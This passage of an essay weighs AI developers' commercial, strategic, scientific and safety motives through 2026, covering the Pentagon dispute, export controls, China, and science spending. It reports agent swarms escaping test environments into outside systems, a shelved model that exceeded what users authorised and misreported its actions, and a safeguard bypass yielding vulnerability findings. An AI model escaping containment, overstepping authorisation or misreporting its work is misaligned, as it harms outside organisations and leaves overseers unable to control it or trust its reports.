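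Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain by a commercial motive, because Hegseth had described the wider punishment two days before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking. The refusal also gives little support to the strategic reading. A company that wanted power over its rivals would have valued its position inside the military, but Anthropic offered to hand the work to one of them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The nearest thing to evidence for this is Michael's recollection that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to either restriction. That would have given Anthropic some control over the military's use of Claude, but none over other developers.

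A safety or mission motive fits best. Anthropic also had its reputation to think of, and giving way might have driven away researchers who had joined because of its principles. Its losses were modest, though it may not have expected this in February. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the California injunction partly protected it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company still warns investors that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection because of the dispute.

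The government still wanted Anthropic's most capable model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Claude Mythos Preview despite the ban. MeriTalk reported that Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" while insisting that Anthropic would not be a Pentagon vendor. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models. It seems to have considered Claude replaceable for most purposes but not for finding software flaws, where Anthropic was well ahead.

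### The orders of June 2026

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in early June 2026. Under its "voluntary framework", developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and that the administration would have needed statutory authority to impose it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been letting the Commerce Department's AI centre test models before release since 2024, as the James Madison Institute notes.

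On June 12 the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version on general sale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order applied worldwide, and even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

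The government was worried about hacking. Anthropic said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code demonstrating an attack, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Amazon develops competing models, but it also owns shares in Anthropic and earns fees on Claude sales. It had little to gain from having Claude taken off the market, so the warning was probably sincere.

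The order's legal basis was weak in places. The Commerce Department had long told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to change that, which suggests the department lacked the power. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement of this kind. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue its case.

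Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rules on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and access returned the next day. Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

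Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter, so it probably took in about $2.3 billion over the 18 days. It must have lost much less than that, because customers could still use older Claude models. The more lasting harm is that Anthropic must now plan for the possibility that officials will withdraw its best product overnight. We can infer little about Anthropic's motives from the episode, because the order was binding and a company concerned about safety might have accepted most of the final conditions willingly.

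OpenAI had more choice, though perhaps not much. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of vetted partners on June 26. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and the best route to a wide release within weeks. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure. General release followed on July 9, so OpenAI gave up 13 days of ordinary sales.

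A delay of that length matters because models age quickly. At Zhang and colleagues' rate of half a model's market share every twelve weeks, and in a market that doesn't grow, a delay of t weeks costs this fraction of the model's lifetime revenue:

1 − 2^(−t/12)

A 13-day delay would mean a loss of about 10 percent, and a full 30 days about 22 percent. The loss would be smaller if the government ran its tests while the developer was still running its own, or if every competitor had to wait just as long. A company that expected such delays would have a reason to finish models earlier and put more of its compute into research, since it could use a finished model internally while waiting. The June 12 order was unusual because it restricted even internal use, by covering Anthropic's foreign researchers.

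Critics of different political leanings concluded that the voluntary system was a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Secrecy makes the rules hard to plan around and probably favours large companies that can afford to keep senior people in Washington.

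### Competition with China as an argument

American developers often tell officials that a policy they want will help the country stay ahead of China. The policies differ a good deal, and each would help the company proposing it:

| Company | What it asked for | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | The right to train on copyrighted works, federal rules in place of state ones, and a tax credit for data centres | Fewer lawsuits, simpler rules and cheaper compute |
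| Meta (2024) | Freedom to publish American open-weight models | Wider use of its Llama models, which it was then giving away |
| Nvidia (2025) | Permission to sell advanced chips in China | Access to a very large market |
| Anthropic (2025) | Tighter controls on chips going to China | Weaker Chinese competitors |

Nvidia and Anthropic both cite American leadership but ask for opposite policies. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones could not. In 2023, Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have sincerely changed his mind because DeepSeek had narrowed the gap with American developers, but by then OpenAI also had far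 more to lose from a licensing rule.

In Naked Capitalism's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie Told by Big Tech* (2026), Mitch Jones of the environmental group Food & Water Watch argues that talk of a race is a pretext for building enormous data centres that local people do not want. In his view, the two sides are not in a race because American companies are trying to build AGI while China mainly wants robots and products with AI in them. He thinks China's language models are good but incidental to its real goal.

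Jones is partly right about the Chinese government. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI use across the economy, including 70 percent adoption in key areas by 2027, and gives much less attention to AGI. But he is wrong to say the same of Chinese companies, since the heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek have both named AGI as their goal.

There is also direct evidence of rivalry, so governments would have reason to worry about a rival's AI even if no company asked them for a tax credit. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the closed American ones and compete with them for customers. Frontier models already have military uses. According to press reports that Anthropic entered into a court record, the company had asked a contractor about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

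A company can cite a real rivalry to argue for policies it wants anyway, so a better test is whether it has accepted a loss because of that rivalry. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Even $300 million would have been about 7 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. This loss was probably larger and more certain than the one from refusing Windsurf, and Anthropic refused these customers because of their connections with a rival country. The ban is one of the better pieces of evidence that developers treat AI as a strategic asset, although Anthropic gave security reasons and a safety motive could have led to the same decision. The ban also protected future sales by making distillation by Chinese developers a little harder.

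The China argument has helped developers get lighter regulation. An executive order of December 2025 sought to discourage state AI laws that conflict with the administration's lighter approach (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A political committee called Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million to oppose restrictive laws and lists Chinese superiority in AI among the outcomes it wants to prevent. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in 2026. But officials have sometimes put other concerns first. In June 2026 the administration restricted the two leading American developers because it feared cyberattacks, even though, as Stratfor warned, this could help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

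### Chinese developers

DeepSeek is probably the Chinese developer least driven by sales. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that paid for its early research. In interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he wanted to find out how to build AGI. He thought Chinese companies had spent too long making money from other people's inventions and should contribute some of their own. He priced DeepSeek's models slightly above cost. He also said that the ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. His reasons combine scientific curiosity with national pride, and he said little about gaining power over competitors.

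Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, are closer to Google and Meta because their large businesses can pay for AI and benefit from it. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and later said it would spend more. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital expenditure of 160 billion yuan, about $23 billion, for 2026. Together these plans come to roughly $41 billion a year, less than 6 percent of what the four largest American spenders expect to invest in 2026.

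The comparison is rough because both companies may have raised their plans, and it leaves out other Chinese spenders such as Tencent and the state telecom companies. Chip controls also prevent Chinese companies from buying everything they want. Still, the difference is so large that competition with China cannot explain most of the American spending, since American developers could probably stay ahead of China for much less. The companies that spend comparable amounts, and so force each other to keep up, are nearly all American.

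The Chinese state puts less money into AI than its language might suggest. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Local governments have invested in developers such as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and some subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. The state has put more into chip making, and its third national chip fund has 344 billion yuan. It is trying to end a dependence on foreign chip technology that the United States has already exploited and that Chinese developers could not end by themselves.

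This policy can work against the developers it is meant to help. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips. The runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips. The following month, according to the newspaper, China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In both cases the government accepted slower progress at its leading AI companies to build up a domestic chip industry. Since 2023, China has also required developers to register public chatbots with the regulator, which gives officials control over releases under published rules.

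Chinese companies have several good reasons to publish the weights of their best models, even though their government calls AI strategic. A developer that is a few months behind cannot charge much for a closed model. Foreign customers who would never send data to a Chinese company can run an open-weight model on their own computers. Developers short of chips can let other firms bear the cost of serving users, and Alibaba hopes that some of those users will rent its cloud. Liang said that keeping a model closed would give only a temporary advantage in a field changing so fast, and that publishing earned DeepSeek respect and helped it attract talent.

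The larger companies publish selectively, which suggests that the commercial reasons matter most to them. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed while releasing smaller ones openly, and ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed. DeepSeek has published its models more consistently, which fits Liang's account of his aims.

Open-weight models help the Chinese government by spreading AI through the economy cheaply, which is a goal of its AI Plus plan, and by reducing what American companies can charge. Officials have been stricter about the people who build the models. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Letting companies give models away while guarding the researchers makes sense if a published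 model is worth little after a year, because the researchers can build the next one.

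## How much do scientific and humanitarian aims receive?

Developers spend very little on science and charity compared with their total spending on AI. OpenAI's nonprofit plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year, which would cover less than five days of OpenAI's own costs. Company leaders often reply that general AI models are the best thing they can offer science and medicine, so the size of their science budgets hardly matters. Budgets cannot settle this question. Better evidence comes from cases where developers have to choose between public benefit and revenue or secrecy.

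### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and a free database of about 350,000 predicted shapes. A year later it expanded the database to more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein then known. Drug companies, which would surely have paid for the predictions, can use them for free.

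Training the final version of AlphaFold 2 took 128 cores of Google's TPU chips about eleven days, according to DeepMind's paper in Nature. Google then charged cloud customers roughly $1 per core-hour, so an outsider would have paid about $34,000. The years of research beforehand cost far more, but Google has not published a total. By comparison, Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2021 was about $25 billion.

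Later in 2021 Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs to develop drugs using the same line of research. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, ran both. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought in $82.5 million upfront and could bring nearly $3 billion more if the work succeeds. It raised $600 million from investors in 2025, equal to less than 1 percent of Alphabet's capital expenditure that year.

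Sharing science freely conflicted with earning drug revenue in May 2024, when DeepMind and Isomorphic announced AlphaFold 3. This version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. Nature published the paper without the code. Academics could use a free web server only for non-commercial work, and it limited daily use and did not let them test their own drug candidates. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's science research, told Nature that DeepMind had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. Hundreds of scientists protested, and in November 2024 DeepMind released the code, still for non-commercial use only.

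DeepMind shared less once sharing would have hurt a business of its own. Revenue was not the only consideration, since academics had the working model within six months. Isomorphic may also do more for patients than another free database would, because clinical trials need funding.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation is on paper one of the richest charities in the world. Inside Philanthropy values the stake the foundation received in October 2025 at $130 billion, far more than the Gates Foundation's assets. By the end of that year, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

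The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or one dollar for every $4,000 it owned at the end of the year. *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million of this, which was for 208 community organisations. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, the economic effects of AI, community programmes and "AI resilience", which means helping society cope with AI's risks. Part of that counts towards an earlier commitment of $25 billion, which has no announced deadline. The foundation's tax return for 2026, which will show what it actually paid, is not due until 2027.

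American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. But the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains that the foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule does not apply. Critics quoted in the article compare the foundation unfavourably with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year. The OpenAI Foundation has some excuse for giving slowly, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, and that excuse will be weaker once the foundation can sell shares on an exchange.

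OpenAI's revenue and adjusted operating loss imply costs of about $20.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, before stock-based pay. That is about $227 million a day:

| Money for science or charity | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's grants in 2025 | $41 million | 4 hours |
| Foundation's community grants announced in October 2026 | $50 million | 5 hours |
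| OpenAI's support for outside science through 2027 | over $250 million | 26 hours |
| Foundation's planned spending over one year | at least $1 billion | 4.4 days |
| Foundation's commitment on diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | 110 days |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes the company's $250 million as including free access to ChatGPT, $50 million for research institutions and work with the Department of Energy. Some of the total is therefore OpenAI's own product, and the cost to OpenAI depends on how it values the free accounts.

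A change in who gets OpenAI's profits may matter more than any of these grants. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their money for the first investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. If an early investor's $1 billion stake had eventually paid $500 billion, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received $400 billion. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave the nonprofit an ordinary stake, plus rights to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

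OpenAI gave up the profit cap to raise capital more easily, choosing money over a public benefit it had promised. The cap would have mattered most if AI had become as valuable as OpenAI's founders hoped. OpenAI argues that a smaller share of a much larger company may be worth more to the public, and the foundation is certainly richer now than when it depended on donations. The nonprofit once did the research itself. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports that its annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit arm took over most of the work.

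### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Together they own about 12.6 percent of the company, so their pledges cover roughly a tenth of Anthropic's equity.

The pledge is fairly good evidence that the founders are not building AI mainly to get rich. It is not evidence either way on whether they want control, since they would keep the separate share that carries their majority vote. The pledge also costs them nothing until they hand over the shares. Founders who gave their shares to foundations they ran would still decide how to use the money.

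Anthropic itself has also begun to bear a cost, recording a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching donations in the third quarter of 2026. The charge equaled about 12 percent of its revenue and is far more than the OpenAI Foundation is known to have paid out. It took no money away from compute, but if Anthropic pays in shares, existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. Matching donations also helps Anthropic recruit people who care about giving.

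### What two discoveries cost

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. OpenAI has not said how much compute or how many staff the proof took.

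OpenAI's work on another Millennium problem in September gives a rough idea of what the Yang–Mills proof cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that an unreleased model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down in finite time. The AI agents took about 88 hours. OpenAI, quoted by Willison, says they produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) on this problem and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. Willison calculates that the 300 billion would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI spends that much in about an hour and a half. If the Yang–Mills proof took ten times as many tokens as Navier–Stokes, it would have cost about $65 million at that price, or 0.3 percent of one quarter's costs. These figures exclude training the model, which OpenAI would have done anyway.

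OpenAI asked outside experts to oversee the release of its October results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that specialists would have to turn into understanding. Five physicists and mathematicians took charge of the Yang–Mills material and at first kept it private while they checked it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, concluded that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish its claim. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, and found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. On November 25, after other researchers had objected to the secrecy, the committee released everything it still held, marked as unassessed.

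In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic has not published the cost, but even at $100 per agent per hour, the search would have cost about $2 million, excluding staff time. That is less than Anthropic spent on compute every half hour that quarter. When CNN published *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* in October, nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did.

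CNN quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

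The Navier–Stokes result had led to a similar dispute over outside mathematicians' unpublished research. Such disputes are more damaging than a missing citation like the one in the Yang–Mills case, because scientists may stop using a developer's tools for new work if they fear losing credit. A developer that cared about science and one that only wanted to sell subscriptions to universities would both have reason to prevent these disputes, even if their own research suffered somewhat.

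### Is building better AI already the mission?

Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, presents AI itself as the source of benefits such as faster medical breakthroughs and scientific discovery, which he says it could bring (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). Some arithmetic supports this argument. The world spends roughly $3 trillion a year on research and development. If a better general model made all of that 1 percent more productive, the gain would be about $30 billion a year, far more than any developer gives in grants, and all the chips used to build the model would have served the mission.

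Mathematics provides good evidence for this. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof also solved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of the subject. AlphaFold is evidence against it, since it was a specialised system that needed little hardware. In medicine, much of the delay comes from laboratory work and clinical trials, which would still be needed with a better model.

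The $30 billion figure also holds only if the model would not otherwise exist. If a rival would have produced an equally good one four months later, the developer has brought the benefit forward by only four months, which is worth about $10 billion. If the developer argues that its rivals move faster because it pushes them, it needs to explain why the faster race is worth the extra spending and danger.

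None of this can be tested by looking at budgets, because a developer that believed the argument would buy the same chips as one that wanted only profit. It would also sell as much as possible to pay for the next model, and it would have a reason to keep its science grants small, since it would expect the money to do more good in a data centre. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus tries to claim a large mission while making the company sound as normal as possible. The same spending fits both descriptions, which makes this easy to do.

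The two aims lead to different choices when a developer decides who may use its model and for what. If general capability is valuable mainly for science, scientists should get the strongest model early, even when paying customers want the computing capacity or rivals might learn from the model. OpenAI published its proofs but at first kept the model that found them to itself. In September it was still considering how to make the model's mathematical abilities more widely available, partly out of concern for responsible use. A published proof gives competitors almost no help in building a better model. DeepMind gave up more when it released AlphaFold's code in 2021, because it gave away the tool as well as the results.

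### Are science projects advertising?

A more cynical explanation is that developers do science to show customers how capable their models are and to attract researchers. The amounts fit this well, since a few million dollars is little to pay for front-page news, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold in 2024. OpenAI's choice of some of the most famous problems in mathematics also fits. But OpenAI described the September effort as an evaluation of its new model, and famous unsolved problems are useful for that because their answers can't have been in the training data.

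Free access for academics can have a similar purpose. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that OpenAI's programme could help its sales to universities. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants fit the advertising explanation less well because, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026), the 163 organisations that shared $50 million in October can use any company's AI, or none.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI also said it would not claim the $1 million Navier–Stokes prize. This doesn't show what motivated OpenAI, because it spends that much in about six minutes and taking the money might have looked petty. OpenAI took a slightly larger risk by letting the Yang–Mills committee publish its criticisms, although it needed somebody independent to vouch for it after the September dispute.

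If a developer did scientific work for advertising, we would expect it to lose interest once the publicity was over. Maintaining a database of 200 million mostly obscure proteins for years is therefore better evidence of a mission motive than solving a famous problem. So would be paying for laboratory tests of findings that may come to nothing. Reserving a fixed share of scarce compute for outside scientists while customers waited would be even stronger evidence. Alphabet puts AGI first in its stated priorities for its chips and doesn't list science separately, although its AGI research may include scientific work.

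## Do safety motives slow the spending or justify it?

Several of the developers that warn most about AI also spend the most on it. They argue that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so careful developers should be at the frontier, and that they need large revenues to stay there. If they are right, a safety motive is a reason to invest more.

### The case for careful developers at the frontier

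Anthropic makes this case most fully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company can push competitors to match it by publishing safety methods for others to adopt and attracting talented people through responsible practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become much more interested in it.

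An earlier essay explains why Anthropic does not simply stay out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. As a reason to spend, the whole argument needs six premises:

- Others would build powerful AI at about the same time without this developer.
- A developer's care makes a real difference to the danger.
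- A developer at the frontier can improve safety elsewhere in ways that one further behind cannot.
- Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of money.
- The developer's care does more good than the extra competition does harm.
- The developer will give up revenue or part of its lead when safety requires it.

The premise that others would get there anyway is true of any single developer today, since rivals overtake a leading model within months. It is less true of the developers as a group, because several of them were founded in response to an existing laboratory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the usual argument for racing resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They reject this argument partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a company that races because it thinks the race is inevitable helps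 to cause it.

Some evidence suggests that care makes a difference, but it has not prevented accidents. Amodei's main example of danger is a swarm of OpenAI's agents that broke out of a test and attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He says less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

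Anthropic's influence on its competitors is easier to trace. In September 2023 it published a policy that required stronger safeguards for stronger models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. It is less clear that safety research requires owning the best model. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time, whereas they can learn a lot from current ones. That is a reason to study strong models, but METR studied Anthropic's without building its own. However, new dangers tend to appear first in unreleased models, which outsiders can examine only with the developer's permission.

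Developing AI at the frontier is expensive, but the harder problem is the harm from extra competition. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose a careful developer has a one-in-three chance of reaching powerful AI first, and would make a catastrophe six percentage points less likely if it did. On average, it reduces the risk by two points. If its presence also makes everyone else hurry enough to add three points of risk, it should have stayed out, unless its influence on other companies makes up the difference. No one can measure these quantities, so a sincere developer could easily misjudge them in its own favour.

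### Why the budget looks the same

A developer that accepts this argument needs chips, customers and the best researchers, just like one that wants power over its rivals. In 2023, TechCrunch obtained a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This clearly fits the strategic reading, but someone who feared careless developers would want that lead just as much.

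A company that wants power tries to keep its lead, while one that wants safety should be willing to give up some of it for extra months of caution. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how much those months might reduce risk, using a model of two rival countries that can stop capability research while continuing their safety programmes. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken. If both pause for 24 months, the chance falls to 7 percent.

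In this model, a country with a one-year lead can get most of the benefit of a one-year agreement by acting alone. But the result assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes its transition to very advanced AI. If the second country must still go through its own dangerous period, even a 24-month mutual pause leaves the chance at 79 percent. Companies also have leads much shorter than a year, so a developer acting alone has less time to give up.

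### What developers have given up

Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude is an early case of a developer giving up a lead. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and by the time Anthropic released Claude the following March, ChatGPT was the best-known AI product in the world. Anthropic probably gave up more than it intended, since hardly anyone expected a chatbot to be so popular. Even so, a company mainly interested in sales or in its lead would have had little reason to hold the model back.

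OpenAI made a comparable decision in September 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model would have powered ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than the previous one in two evaluations, which covered whether it kept to what users had authorised and how it reported its own actions.

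OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was probably about a month. In a market that did not grow, a delay that long would cost a model about a fifth of its lifetime revenue. OpenAI lost less than that because customers could keep using the previous model. It also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. The timing was also convenient, as OpenAI's president signed a safety accord at the White House the next day.

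A developer's own researchers can still use a model after its release is cancelled. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI had also recently paused development of some models over similar concerns. Such pauses slow research as well as sales, so if they last, they are better evidence of a safety motive than a cancelled release. Jackson credits OpenAI for all of this but thinks a private company should not decide whether a dangerous product reaches the public.

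Developers have weakened their promises about future pauses. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped this commitment. The new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told the magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop by itself if competitors were racing ahead. In 2025, OpenAI had already said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind had said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

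These changes follow from the argument for being at the frontier. If a careful developer does good only by keeping up, it should not promise to fall behind. But the same reasoning excuses it from almost any restraint that would set it back, and it makes each company's safeguards depend on its least careful competitor. By September, Anthropic arguably met both conditions for a delay under its February policy. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the company as winning the race, and Amodei was warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet. He asked for the whole industry to slow down.

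### How much goes to safety, and whether it sells

Few figures show how much of AI developers' work goes to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The following May, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune cited people familiar with the matter as saying it had never received anything close to that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Fortune that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI then had well over a thousand employees. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which is too vague to check.

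Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret because safety research can produce better products. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. They wanted AI to do what people want even when nobody can write down the goal exactly. OpenAI later applied the method to language models and found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT used the same technique, so the spending on safety also had great commercial value.

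A reputation for caution can also attract customers. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart within days. Amodei says that the pressure to match good practices sometimes comes from customers as well as recruits. Where safety brings in enough revenue to cover its cost, a company without any safety motive would provide it too. Companies would still need a safety motive to take measures that customers cannot see or do not value, such as slowing research on models that may never be sold.

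### Slowing down, but only together

Amodei's September proposal has three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step. Amodei says the other two would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

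Support for pacing was already wide. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement on the subject, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk spoke in favour soon after Amodei's essay. But such statements require little sacrifice, because an executive who would slow down only if every rival did the same gives up no relative position. The offer is especially easy for whoever is ahead to make, since a freeze would preserve the ranking.

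Pacing as Amodei defines it would not necessarily reduce spending either. He says it does not mean halting training, and a developer could move compute from capability research to safety work or serving customers. In Mills (2026), *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Kokotajlo makes a similar proposal, that the leading companies should stop using their enormous computing power to improve models. If a developer is really pacing, the share of its compute used for capability research should fall, which could serve as a practical test.

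There is little public sign of such a shift at Anthropic during the autumn. The company signed further compute contracts after September, and METR found in October that Anthropic's progress was accelerating. In September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", but Anthropic has told investors that it will rely on recursive self-improvement. In November Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, alongside risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing. He said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily.

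### Why agreement is hard

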